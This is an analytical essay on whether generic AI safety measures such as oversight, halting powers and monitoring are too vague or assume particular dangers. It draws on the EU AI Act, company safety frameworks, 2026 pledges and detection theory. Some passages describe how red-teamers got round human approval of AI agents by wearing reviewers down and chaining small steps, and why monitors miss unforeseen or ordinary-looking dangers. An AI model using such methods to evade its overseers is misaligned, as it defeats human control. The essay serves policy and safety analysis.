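# The objection that generic AI safety measures are too vague to protect against anything

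## What counts as a generic AI safety measure, and the two objections to it

A generic AI safety measure is a precaution meant to reduce harm from many dangers, including ones nobody has identified yet. The usual examples are human oversight, monitoring, caution, slower development and the power to switch a system off. The first objection to such measures is that they are worded so loosely that no conduct violates them and no test can evaluate them. The second is that any measure precise enough to carry out relies on an assumption about the kind of danger, so it fails against other kinds.

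### Failure modes, threat models and coverage

Engineers call each way a thing can go wrong a failure mode. *Failure Mode*, a reference page from the engineering body IEEE, gives the example of a capacitor, an electronic part that can fail open, fail short or drift from its proper value. The page's definition covers types of failure that someone has observed or predicted, so a list of failure modes omits any that nobody has thought of. With AI, the term covers how a system is used as well as how it works. A chatbot giving the wrong dose of a medicine is one failure mode, and a fraudster using a working chatbot to write convincing letters is another.

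A threat model is an explicit account of what could cause harm, by what route and with what abilities. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), analysts build one for misuse by identifying plausible ways a powerful system could lead to harm, describing the people who might cause it and their motives, and working out what the system would let them do. Companies that build the most capable models already use threat models. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the severe-risk policies that twelve of them had published by December 2025. The three most common threat models are help with biological weapons, help with cyberattacks, and AI that automates AI research.

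Suppose a company filters its chatbot's input to block questions about making biological weapons. It also lets a duty officer halt the training or operation of any model, for any reason. The filter is a specific measure because it rests on an explicit threat model, in which a malicious person lacks some piece of knowledge and gets it by asking the chatbot. It does nothing about a model that hacks into a bank. The power to halt is a generic measure because it isn't tied to a particular danger. The officer can use it against the weapon-maker, the hacking model, or something nobody has described.

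Real policies often mix generic and specific measures. METR counts eight of the twelve companies as having conditions for halting development. Halting is a general measure, but it is triggered when a specific capability of concern appears before the safeguards for it are ready. European law comes closer to a purely generic measure. It lets the European Commission have AI models recalled, and a recall takes a model off the market whatever is wrong with it. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) gives 2 August 2026 as the start date for this power.

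People want generic measures because every list of failure modes is incomplete. In April 2025 Microsoft published a list for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own with software tools. It drew on interviews with practitioners and on threat modelling across several companies. Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) reports that the company added seven categories after a year of attacks by its own testers, and that nobody had anticipated some of what they found. One new category covers agents that operate a computer through its screen, where an attacker can hide instructions in text too small for a person to notice. Other dangers are discovered only after people have been harmed. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute points to reports of mental and physical harm among chatbot users, where developers had built filters for forbidden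 content but had not expected very long conversations to weaken a model's safety training. Hansson (2006), in *Safe Design*, holds that engineers in general can never escape uncertainty about new types of failure. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) offers developers a checklist for safety cases, the structured arguments that a system is safe enough. It suggests including at least one threat that nobody in the literature is discussing, though the list would still be incomplete.

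The coverage of a measure is the set of failure modes for which it reduces the chance or size of harm. Let F be the set of all failure modes of a system, known or not, and L the set of those that someone has listed. The coverage of the bioweapon filter lies inside L. People value the power to halt for the part of its coverage that is in F but outside L, and most of the difficulty arises because nobody can enumerate that part. Coverage also describes how broad a measure's protection is, but gives little indication of how strong it is. A measure that slightly reduces a thousand risks may be worth less than one that eliminates a single large risk.

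Designers of computers for aircraft and cars deliberately write down the types and number of faults that a system must survive. Kopetz (2004), in *The Fault Hypothesis for the Time-Triggered Architecture*, calls this statement a fault hypothesis. It divides all possible faults into covered and uncovered ones. AI researchers have done less of this. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025) finds good progress on stating what a safeguard guarantees, but less on stating which failure modes it does not cover.

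### Vague, general, abstract and unverifiable

The word "vague" covers several complaints that have different remedies. In *What Vagueness and Inconsistency Tell Us About Interpretation*, Soames (2010) recalls telling a benefits officer that both his children were over 21. The officer called this too vague, because some children stay eligible until 26. The answer was clear but covered too many ages for the officer's purpose.

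In philosophy, a term is vague to the extent that it has borderline cases, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness*. "Tall" is vague because no measurement or analysis will settle whether a man of 1.8 metres is tall. A term is general if it covers many cases, and it can be general without being vague. "Prime number" covers infinitely many numbers but has no borderline cases. The officer was using "vague" in a looser sense, also recorded in the encyclopedia, to mean too general.

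A measure is abstract when it states an aim without specifying what to do. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code for companies with the most advanced models, contains both abstract and concrete measures. One abstract measure commits signatories to a framework that keeps the serious risks from their models "acceptable". A concrete one commits them to confirming that framework at least two weeks before a model goes on the market.

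Other measures are unverifiable because nobody is in a position to check them. "Delete every copy of the model" has a plain meaning, but no outsider can establish that the last copy is gone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes this problem from vagueness with the example of a mother who cannot tell by looking whether her son is obese. She can find out by weighing him and calculating his body mass index, whereas "tall" is vague because no instrument will find the height at which men become tall.

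A critic who shows that a safety measure is general has not yet shown that it is vague. The rule "Stop every run when the alarm sounds" is general but exact. "Take reasonable care with pathogen data" is specific, since it covers one kind of data and one kind of danger, but it is vague, since people will disagree about what care is reasonable.

Even exact wording can become vague when circumstances change. According to the encyclopedia, borderline cases are to be expected in unfamiliar situations because people haven't developed criteria for decisions they haven't needed to make. For example, "every run" is clear enough inside one company's data centre, but less clear when an agent has started further agents on a customer's machines. Such cases will arise more often with a measure intended for unforeseen dangers than with most other measures.

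### The two objections, premise by premise

The vagueness objection turns on operational content: what a measure requires or forbids, stated so that an observer could tell whether somebody did it.

1. Nobody can evaluate a safety measure without being able to tell whether people followed it.
2. An observer can tell that only if the measure has operational content.
3. Generic measures such as "be cautious" and "keep a human in the loop" lack operational content, because almost any conduct fits the words.
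4. Therefore nobody can evaluate generic measures, and the belief that they protect anyone has no support.

The argument depends mostly on premise 3, which is false as a claim about all generic measures, since the alarm rule is generic and an inspector with access to the logs could check it. The objection therefore has to be argued separately for each measure's wording. Premise 1 is also open to doubt, because a researcher could tell half of a set of engineering teams to be careful, tell the other half nothing, and compare their accidents without grading anyone's care. Even if every premise holds, the conclusion is weaker than the popular claim that such measures protect against nothing. An appeal to caution may lead an engineer to check a result twice, which can prevent harm whether or not anyone grades the engineer's care.

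The hidden-assumption objection begins where a measure does have operational content.

1. To carry out a measure, somebody must know which signal to act on, who acts, and what the act is.
2. Those details reduce harm only if the danger has matching features: it gives the signal, it leaves time to act, and the act stops it.
3. Together these features amount to a threat model, whether or not anybody has written it down.
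4. A danger that nobody foresaw may lack some of them.
5. Therefore nobody can count on a generic measure, once it is precise enough to carry out, against a danger that nobody foresaw.

In the duty officer example, halting a run helps if the officer learns of the trouble in time, the harm ends when the run ends, and the model is on machines the company controls. The last condition fails if a thief has copied the model, and the first may fail if the harm builds up slowly among users. The rule about the alarm only shifts the difficulty to whoever built the alarm, who had to decide what would set it off.

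Structural engineering has an old version of the same problem. A bridge with a safety factor of 2 can carry twice the greatest load it will meet in practice. Hansson reports that standard accounts include "possibly unknown failure mechanisms" among the things this extra strength compensates for. Yet each factor typically guards against one mechanism, so a bridge may need one factor for permanent bending and another for metal fatigue. Extra strength does help against surprises that act through load, but it doesn't protect the crew of a passing ship from things thrown off the bridge. Hansson gives this as an example of a danger that designers have not usually considered their responsibility.

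So the objection is right that a generic measure has limits that its wording may not show. Whether those limits matter depends on premise 4, which states only a possibility. To conclude that generic measures usually fail against new dangers, a critic would have to show that new dangers usually lack the features in question. That is an empirical question about how far a given measure's coverage extends beyond the list.

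Hardly anyone argues for either objection in full. AI as Normal Technology's *AI safety is not a model property* argues that safety questions mean little without a specified context, which is close to premise 2 of the hidden-assumption objection. But the essay is mainly about misuse, and its main example is evidence against a specific measure, training a model to refuse to help with biological weapons. Most of the questions involved in making such a weapon are ordinary biology, so a model certain never to help would have to refuse all bioengineering questions. The essay also supports monitoring, which is about as generic as a measure can be. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay criticises assuming a hazard and then working out how it would lead to harm, which is a stronger objection to lists of dangers than to general safeguards. Hansson, who writes about engineering, defends general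 reserves. He would keep the lifeboats on a ship that calculations showed to be practically unsinkable, because the calculations might be wrong.

### Why more detail does not settle the matter

Answering one objection tends to strengthen the other. "Keep the system under human oversight" is open to the vagueness objection, so suppose a company rewrites it to require an employee's approval for every action that spends money or deletes files. An auditor can check compliance with the new rule, but it works only if harm comes from single actions, each alarming enough for an attentive employee to refuse. Microsoft found that its testers got round human approval more consistently than they exploited any other weakness. They wore reviewers down with requests, and they built chains of small steps that did damage together, though no single step clearly called for review. The company could return to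 the loose wording, which in principle covers such chains, but then nobody could tell whether it was complying.

Fault-tolerant computing has a trade-off of this kind with numbers attached. Suppose a system must survive the failure of any k of its units. If a failed unit simply falls silent, k + 1 units are enough, since one survivor can do the work. If a failed unit may do anything at all, including sending contradictory messages to its neighbours, Kopetz gives the requirement as 3k + 1. To survive one failure, then, the designer needs two units under the narrow assumption and four under the general one. Powell (2004), in *Matching Distributed System Models to Reality*, sets out what this does to reliability:

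P(system works) = P(system works, given the assumption) × P(assumption holds) + ε

ε is the chance that the system works even though the assumption is false. A more general assumption holds at least as often as a narrower one that implies it, so generalizing the assumption never lowers the second factor. The first factor can fall, because faults can occur in more places with four units than with two.

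Powell's example has units that fail on average once in five years and a mission of ten hours. If units only ever fail by falling silent, the two-unit design fails on about 5 missions in 100 million, and the more general four-unit design fails on about 3 in 10 million, six times as often. But units also fail in other ways. In experiments on units without an error detector, Kopetz reports roughly one failure of another kind for every fifty silent ones. At that ratio, the two-unit design in Powell's example fails on about 9 missions in a million, some thirty times as often as the four-unit design. The general assumption is worth making when the narrow one is wrong often enough, but we don't know how often that is for an AI danger that nobody has listed.

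The four-unit design also shows that the two objections do not form a strict dilemma. Its specification is exact, yet it assumes nothing about how a unit fails. It does assume that at most one unit fails at a time and that the units fail independently. Kopetz provides a fallback, the "never-give-up" strategy, for events that break these assumptions, such as a burst of interference that knocks out all communication and several units at once. This fallback has its own fault hypothesis.

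## The objection that "oversight" and "caution" rule nothing out

One way to find out what a safety measure requires is to ask what it rules out. Karl Popper applied this test to scientific theories in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1959), arguing that the more possible observations a theory prohibits, the more we learn from being told that it is true. Much of the usual safety vocabulary does badly on this test. If a company could run its laboratory in any way and still truthfully claim to be "exercising caution", then its promise of caution gives us no information about how it runs the laboratory.

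### Three ways to promise human review

Suppose a bank uses an AI system to decide on loans and flag doubtful applications for a person to check. The bank could describe this check in several ways, and the evidence needed to show that it had broken its word would depend greatly on the description.

| What the bank promises | What would show a breach | What the bank may still do |
|---|---|---|
| "Humans oversee the system" | Almost nothing, short of finding that no employee has any role in it | Have one employee glance at a monthly summary |
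| "A trained reviewer sees every flagged case" | One flagged application in the log that no trained reviewer opened | Approve each case after two seconds, or set the system to flag hardly anything |
| "Reviewers catch 90% of planted errors within ten minutes" | A test in which reviewers catch clearly fewer | Miss the kinds of error that nobody thought to plant |

Inspectors need to plant a fair number of errors to test the 90% target. If they plant ten and the reviewers catch eight, the result shows very little, because a team that really does catch 90% would do that badly or worse about one time in four. Catching only 83 out of a hundred would be good evidence that the bank is missing the target, since a team that met it would score that low or lower only about one time in fifty.

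The more exact promises differ from the looser ones in more than strictness. A bank whose reviewers catch 95% of planted errors still breaks the flagged-case promise if one flagged application goes unread. A critic who demands more precision therefore also has to say which conduct should be excluded.

The strongest form of the vagueness objection is that people come to believe in a protection no one has promised, even though no one has lied. Companies and legislators tend to write "humans oversee the system", and the public pictures something like the 90% target. Whether this happens in practice depends on the wording of the texts, and the most important text on human oversight is European.

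### What Article 14 asks for and what it leaves open

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires providers to design "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring, credit and policing, so that people can "effectively" oversee them while they are in use. Human oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and the measures must match the risks, the system's autonomy and the context.

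The article then requires that overseers be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, watch for anomalies, and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse that output, and to halt the system with a stop button or something similar. They should remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine recommends.

Some of these requirements clearly rule things out. If an inspector finds no way to halt a system, the system is in breach. The rule for remote biometric identification, in which a system picks people out by their faces or other bodily features, is even more exact. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it, and an auditor can count the verifications. The drafters allowed an exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where the two-person rule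 is considered disproportionate under EU or national law.

Most of the article is looser. Providers must give overseers these abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate". The article sets no minimum rate at which overseers must catch errors, no limit on how many cases one person may handle per hour, and no minimum time per case. It also requires providers only to *enable* people to notice anomalies. If the overseers at a hospital miss every serious error in a year, the provider can still argue that its manual and interface enabled them to do better. The item on automation bias has the same weakness, because a person can be aware of the tendency and still give in to it. A separate article requires the organisation using the system to appoint overseers with the "necessary" competence, training and authority, but doesn't say how much is necessary.

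These open-ended words also affect companies, because a provider may not know in advance what counts as a breach of its duties. A breach can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

Article 14's two-person rule resembles the bank's promise about flagged cases, and its word "effectively" is close to the promise that "humans oversee the system". Nothing in the article resembles the bank's 90% target. Article 14 does rule some things out, but a critic can fairly say that it is most exact about equipment and procedure and least exact about whether oversight works.

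### Green's review of 41 oversight policies

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green collected 41 policies that prescribe human oversight of public-sector algorithms, which officials use for decisions such as whom to detain before trial. He sorted the policies by what they require of the human, then compared those requirements with research on how people behave when an algorithm advises them.

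He found three approaches. Some policies restrict decisions made *solely* by a machine. The best-known example is Article 22 of the EU's data protection law, which gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to such decisions when they have serious effects on them. Other policies stress that officials may depart from the algorithm's advice. The most demanding policies require the human's part to be "meaningful".

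The vagueness objection is strongest against the restriction on solely automated decisions. An agency can avoid the restriction by having an employee sign off on each result, however little thought the employee gives it. The word "meaningful" is supposed to prevent this, but it needs a test of its own, and Green found that policies give little guidance on what would count as meaningful.

His main argument, though, is that people cannot do what these policies expect of them. He draws on an experiment he ran with Yiling Chen, reported in *Disparate Interactions* (2019), in which lay participants predicted whether defendants would fail to appear in court or be rearrested. Even when shown the algorithm's prediction, participants were less accurate than the algorithm alone, and they could not judge its accuracy or their own.

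Green concludes that oversight requirements can do harm. They make it easier for an agency to adopt a faulty or controversial algorithm, because a human is supposed to catch its mistakes. When a mistake gets through, the agency and the vendor can blame that human. He calls the result a false sense of security. This criticism is more serious than the complaint that vague requirements are useless, because without an oversight rule, the agency might have had to defend the algorithm itself.

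This evidence has two limits. Most of it concerns whether oversight works, which is a separate question from whether the wording is vague. To show that people fail as overseers, researchers first had to define success. A policy that told officials to correct an algorithm's errors would be specific enough to act on, yet Green's evidence suggests it would often fail. Green also infers the false reassurance from how the policies work rather than measuring it, for instance by comparing agencies with and without an oversight rule. The inference is plausible, and some officials have cited a human in the loop to defend a disputed tool, but we don't know how many algorithms agencies would have rejected without that reassurance.

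Green's remedy also weakens the objection that oversight is hopelessly vague. He would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, produce evidence that its proposed form of oversight works, and then submit the justification and the evidence to public review. To produce that evidence, the agency must first write down what its overseers are supposed to achieve.

### Three charges against the precautionary principle

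The argument about "caution" is older than modern AI and comes mostly from environmental policy, where the precautionary principle has appeared in treaties since the 1980s. Under the version that governments adopted at the 1992 Rio Earth Summit, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of "serious or irreversible damage".

Daniel Bodansky called the precautionary principle "too vague to serve as a regulatory standard" in *Scientific Uncertainty and the Precautionary Principle* (1991), because it does not specify how much caution to take. A regulator can cite it to justify either banning a pesticide or ordering another study. The 1992 Rio version is open to the same complaint. It rules out scientific uncertainty as an excuse for delay, but an official who wants to do nothing can still judge that the threat is not serious enough or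 the measure is not cost-effective.

Cass Sunstein's complaint is nearly the reverse. In *Laws of Fear* (2005) he accepts weak versions like Rio's as sensible but thinks they say little that anybody would deny. He objects to the strong version, which requires regulators to act against any activity that might cause serious harm unless its sponsors can prove it safe. Sunstein argues that this forbids every option, including doing nothing, because every option carries risks. If regulators keep a new drug off the market until they are sure of it, they protect people from its side effects but leave others to die of the disease, so the strong version forbids both approving the drug and delaying it. Sunstein thinks people fail to notice this because they consider only some of the risks, typically the ones that are easy to picture. The same argument applies to slowing AI development, which postpones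 the medicines that AI might help to find as well as the dangers.

In *The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent*, Martin Peterson (2006) proves that no version of the principle he considers can meet all three conditions he sets for a reasonable decision rule. He takes the principle to mean that, of two acts, we should prefer the one less likely to lead to a fatal outcome, other things being suitably equal. The first condition is that a person's preferences form a complete and consistent ranking. The second is that an act is better than another if it turns out at least as well whatever happens and better in some cases. The third is that if an act becomes less likely to bring a good non-fatal result and more likely to bring a worse one, some reduction in its chance of a fatal result exactly makes up for the loss.

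The trouble is easiest to see with the trade-off condition. Suppose a mine can choose between two ways of digging, one slightly less deadly but also slightly less productive. According to the condition, there is some difference in deadliness at which the two methods are equally good. According to the principle, the less deadly method is better however small the difference, so the condition and the principle can't both be right. Thomas Boyer-Kassem (2017), in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?*, rejects the condition, partly on the ground that deaths and lost output may have no common measure. Someone who thinks any reduction in the risk of death is worth any amount of coal will also reject it, but very few people live that way, and no mine could operate on that basis.

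These three charges cannot all be true of the same principle. A principle that excludes nothing cannot paralyse anyone or contradict any other condition. Sunstein's and Peterson's arguments apply only to a version with definite content, while Bodansky's applies only to a version without it. A critic can combine them only by claiming that people who appeal to caution switch between versions, defending the weak one when challenged and relying on the strong one when they want something stopped. I think that is a fair complaint about some advocates, but it gives no reason to think every version is defective.

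Per Sandin and colleagues (2002), including Hansson and Peterson, defended the principle in *Five Charges Against the Precautionary Principle*, four years before Peterson published his proof. They admit that the principle is often poorly specified, but reply that it can be made more specific and that rival rules for deciding under uncertainty need specifying too. Sandin had earlier worked out what to specify: the kind of threat, how uncertain it may be, what action follows, and whether that action is obligatory or only permitted. They also reject the charge that the principle would forbid everything, because its users can require some level of evidence, beyond the bare possibility of harm, before it applies.

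Daniel Steel (2015) gives the fullest answer to Sunstein in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*. Steel argues that any usable version of the principle has a harm condition, a knowledge condition and a recommended precaution. It must also be consistent, meaning that it may not recommend a precaution that it would also recommend against. If a ban on a drug threatens harm as serious as the drug does, on evidence as good, that version cannot justify the ban, and its user has to adjust the conditions. Among the precautions that survive, Steel prefers the less costly. This removes the paralysis because harms on each side no longer count equally regardless of how weak the evidence for them is.

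In both defences, the philosophers concede part of Bodansky's objection. They treat the precautionary principle as a template that gives no guidance until someone specifies a harm, a knowledge condition and a precaution. An AI company could do so by promising to withhold a model (the precaution) if testers find credible evidence (the knowledge condition) that it would substantially help a novice make a biological weapon (the harm). Terms like "credible" and "substantially" would still need defining, but an observer could imagine the company breaking that promise. A company that promises only to be cautious has specified none of the three, so the philosophers' defences don't answer the objection to its promise.

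### What companies' safety frameworks commit them to

Frontier safety frameworks are the policies that AI companies publish on severe risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded twelve of them against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's framework scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere's lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%.

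Their examples of vagueness closely match the objection. Companies often set their limits at "severe" or "acceptable" risk without giving a measurable condition, and all twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate. Most use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for steps as large as pausing development, often without making clear who has the final decision. A company could hardly break a promise that it "may consider" a pause. Several companies also measure risk relative to their competitors, so the whole industry could lower its standards together while each company still followed its own policy. Stelling and colleagues conclude that outsiders struggle to predict what a company will do, or to determine afterwards whether it kept its commitments.

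However, the median of 18% doesn't measure vagueness alone, because a framework also loses marks for leaving things out. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on involving internal auditors, and the median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was zero. The standard is also demanding, since nuclear power and aviation have had decades to develop their practices. The graders looked at what companies had written down, so a careful company with a thin document would score badly.

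The companies could improve considerably by copying one another. A framework that combined the best existing practice on every criterion would score 51%, nearly three times the median. On governance, which covers who decides and who checks, it would score 75% against a median of 20%. Vagueness about governance therefore looks like a choice, because some competitor has usually managed to be exact. On analysing and evaluating risk, the combined framework would score only 28%. Vagueness there may be more excusable, since it's possible that nobody yet knows how to be exact about the level of danger.

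Most of the companies scored close to zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks. Their frameworks focus on categories chosen in advance, such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. They mostly omit the unlisted dangers that generic measures are meant for, which is a different fault from addressing those dangers vaguely.

Loose wording may also become more attractive to companies as these documents gain legal force. California's SB 53 provides for fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework, though Stelling and colleagues note that it is still unclear what counts as a violation. A company faces little risk under such a law if its framework promises little of substance. Stelling and colleagues also found that some commitments had already weakened between versions without clear justification, though they do not attribute this to the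 law.

### Turning eight promises into thirty questions

In 2023 leading AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including testing models before release and protecting them from theft. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) checked whether the sixteen companies that had signed by 2024 kept these commitments. They found that the text gave no clear test of whether a company had done enough. So they split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the original, and looked for public evidence from each company on each one.

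OpenAI scored 83%, Apple scored 13%, and the sixteen companies averaged 53%. They did worst on protecting model weights, the files of numbers that make up a trained model and that someone would have to copy to steal it. They averaged 17% on this, and eleven scored zero.

At first, this seems to answer the vagueness objection, because every company would have passed if the promises had ruled nothing out. Some of the indicators are concrete, such as whether a company offers rewards to outsiders who report flaws in its AI systems and whether it reports the results of its safety evaluations.

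Other indicators are as vague as the commitments they came from. Wang and colleagues turned one commitment into four questions: whether the company empowers its trust and safety teams, advances AI safety research, takes steps to advance privacy, and takes steps to protect children. A single published paper might count as advancing safety research, or it might take a large department. The researchers settled such questions during scoring, writing more specific criteria when the scorers disagreed. This was reasonable, but it means they set the standard for passing after the companies had made the promise, and another team could equally well have set a different one.

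The zeros also need careful interpretation. A company received one whenever the researchers failed to find sufficient public documentation, even though only one of the eight commitments was about public reporting. A company could have guarded its model weights very well and told nobody, perhaps for good security reasons. The difference between 13% and 83% therefore partly reflects a disclosure requirement that the scorers added. A few of the signatories also mostly do not develop models and had few weights to guard.

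Even the scope of the promises changed. In July 2023 they covered generative models more powerful overall than any the industry had then released. When more companies signed that September, the White House changed this to models more powerful than the signing company's own best model. Under the July wording, the promises might never have covered any model from a company that always stayed a little behind the leaders.

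The study supports the objection to the 2023 text but suggests that such texts don't have to be vague. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify the goal and the evidence that would show it had been met, target the companies they suit, and include a way for the public to verify them. None of this requires listing the dangers in advance, since a promise can be generic and still easy to check, like the rule about stopping every run when the alarm sounds.

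### The pledges of 2026

Two sets of pledges from the autumn of 2026 show how much of this advice governments and companies have taken. On 4 December the Ditchley Foundation, a British organisation that hosts discussions of international affairs, published the Dumfries House Principles, which came out of a meeting King Charles III held with AI leaders in September. One of the ten, as listed in Thesis9's *Are the King’s ‘Machina Carta’ AI Rules Legally Binding?* (2026), is "Prudence at the frontier is common sense". This gives no instruction, and a company could sincerely endorse it whether it was halting its research or doubling it. Another principle, quoted in ABC News' *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* (2026), is that AI should be "safe, honest and transparent by design". This excludes more, since a company that deliberately built a deceptive product would violate it,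 but it sets no threshold for any of the three qualities.

It is also unclear who has promised what. LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* follows the BBC in naming Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft among the signatories. The Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) says participants from these companies contributed to the principles, but does not call them signatories.

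The Ditchley Foundation presents the principles as a way to ask the right questions when new dilemmas arise, and disclaims any aim "to prescribe a regulatory system". *King Charles’s AI summit produces 10 principles for human-centred AI* (Constantin, 2026) describes them as values and limits against which companies and governments can judge their own choices. The vagueness objection has less force against a document meant for reflection, provided that nobody later cites it as a safeguard. Thesis9, citing Politico, reports that each principle also comes with practical implications. One is a chance to appeal to a human being when AI is involved in the most consequential decisions on health, justice, education and security. If a patient were refused treatment on an AI system's advice and found no human to appeal to, that would be evidence of a breach.

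The Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, which President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed at the White House on 29 September, is more definite. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes its four layers. Each company is to have "robust internal controls" that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment and ensure the models do not hack or access technical systems "in unintended ways". An internal team must make sure the controls work and any problems are fixed. An independent outside auditor or evaluator must assess the same controls, and an independent committee of the board must receive the reports.

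Much of the Joint Commitment does rule something out, because anyone can tell whether a company has a board committee or has hired an auditor. But the auditor's task is to establish whether the controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what is intended. If a company intends its monitoring to sample one conversation in a million, and it does, the auditor can truthfully report that the monitoring is operating as intended. The word "robust" could rule out such weak monitoring, but it has no stated measure. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, objects that companies are free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, regards the document as in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation, but finds that it leaves other questions of governance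 unanswered.

The companies signed the agreement, but no means of enforcing it was announced. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump called it "morally binding". Since then, the White House's AI task force and the developers have agreed on dates, which make it easier to tell when a company has failed to comply. According to LaCasse, who cites Semafor, the internal teams and the partnerships with outside evaluators are due by 31 December 2026, and the internal controls and the independent committees by 31 January 2027. The people who will check the controls are therefore due a month before the controls themselves. It is not known what will happen to a company that misses either date.

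## The objection that general measures assume particular dangers

If a bank's reviewers catch 90% of planted errors, the bank has still learned little about how well they catch the kinds of error nobody thought to plant. The hidden-assumption objection extends this worry to every generic measure precise enough to carry out. Part of the case is mathematical, and a very small example shows how it works.

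### Counting what a detector catches

Suppose an AI system could do four things that nobody has yet seen it do: A, B, C and D. Two of them are dangerous, but nobody knows whether the dangerous pair is AB, AC, AD, BC, BD or CD. A monitoring program raises an alarm only for A. It catches one of the two dangers in the three pairs that include A, and neither danger in the other three. If the six pairs are equally likely, it catches a quarter of the dangers on average. It also flags a quarter of the behaviours, so it does no better than a monitor that picks one behaviour at random.

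The same holds for larger numbers. Let there be N unseen behaviours, of which k are dangerous, and let every set of k be equally likely. Each behaviour then has probability k/N of being dangerous. A detector that flags a fraction f of the behaviours flags fN of them, so the number of dangerous ones it catches is on average

fN × k/N = fk

A detector that flags a given fraction of the system's possible behaviours catches, on average, the same fraction of the dangers. Choosing those behaviours cleverly works no better than choosing them at random. To catch 90% of the dangers, the detector would have to flag 90% of everything the system might do.

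Computer scientists call results of this kind no-free-lunch theorems. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) illustrates them with an example about oatmeal. On each of three mornings, someone predicts whether the oatmeal will be tasty, knowing only whether it was tasty on the previous mornings. There are eight possible histories and 128 possible prediction rules. Every rule makes no mistakes in one history, one mistake in three, two mistakes in three, and three mistakes in one. Across the eight histories, predicting the same as yesterday therefore works no better than predicting the opposite.

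If every pattern of safe and dangerous behaviours is equally likely at the start, more testing doesn't help predict the untested behaviours. Suppose a system has ten possible behaviours, each either safe or dangerous, which makes 2¹⁰ = 1,024 equally likely patterns. A team tests six behaviours and finds them all safe. The remaining 2⁴ = 16 patterns are still equally likely, and each untested behaviour is dangerous in eight of them, so its chance of being dangerous is still one half. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) makes the same point for any number of inputs and labels.

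Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, describes the formula behind the theorems he first published in the 1990s. In its simplest form it is

expected performance = Σ P(f) × (performance on f)

where the sum runs over every possible problem f, and P(f) is the probability of meeting that problem. P(f) describes the world and the other factor describes the method, so a method does well only to the extent that it suits the problems it actually meets. A good track record does not get round this. Wolpert compares a scientist who picks whichever method did best on held-back data with a scientist who picks whichever did worst. Over all possible problems, the contrary scientist wins as often as the sensible one, once wins are weighted by their size. A company that buys the detector with the best record on past failures is therefore assuming that future failures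 will be similar.

### Learning to notice unfamiliar inputs

A natural reply is that a safeguard can flag whatever is unfamiliar, without anyone having to guess which behaviours are dangerous. Researchers call this out-of-distribution detection. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) asked whether any algorithm is guaranteed to learn it. In their setup, the algorithm trains only on normal examples. It is then tested on a mixture of normal and unfamiliar examples in unknown proportions, and must classify the normal ones and flag the others. They call detection learnable over a set of situations if a single algorithm, given enough normal examples, can get as close as we like to the lowest error possible with the classifiers available to it in every one of those situations.

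No algorithm can learn detection across all possible situations, except in trivial cases, because normal and abnormal cases can look the same. If an employee's account downloads large files at midnight, the user might be a hard-working employee or a thief with a stolen password. Whether to flag the account depends on how common thieves are, and an algorithm trained only on data from honest employees has no information about that.

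Fang and colleagues then assumed that normal and unfamiliar inputs never overlap, and found that detection can still fail. It fails when the available classifiers have limited complexity and there is no cap on how many inputs they may accept as normal, provided a mild technical condition also holds. Limited complexity is normally enough to guarantee ordinary learning. For fully connected neural networks, a standard design, detection without overlap is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital inputs meet this requirement, but that helps little in practice. A greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels, with 256 shades per pixel, has 256⁷⁸⁴ possible versions, a number with 1,889 digits, and the theorem guarantees success only as the training data grow without limit.

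The result holds for more than one way of scoring detectors. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, proved similar limits for a score that needs no alarm threshold. This score measures how often a detector ranks a random normal input as more normal than a random unfamiliar one.

Fang and colleagues also found conditions under which detection works. If there are only finitely many kinds of normal data, detection is learnable exactly when, for each kind, a single classifier can come close to the best possible result on the normal inputs and on every sort of unfamiliar input at once. Images with clearly different subjects and styles are a favourable case, but relying on such differences assumes that the danger will look strange. They conclude that nobody should expect one algorithm to work everywhere. Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs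 would flag many harmless ones and miss a competent fraud, which looks ordinary.

### An alarm that watches one quantity

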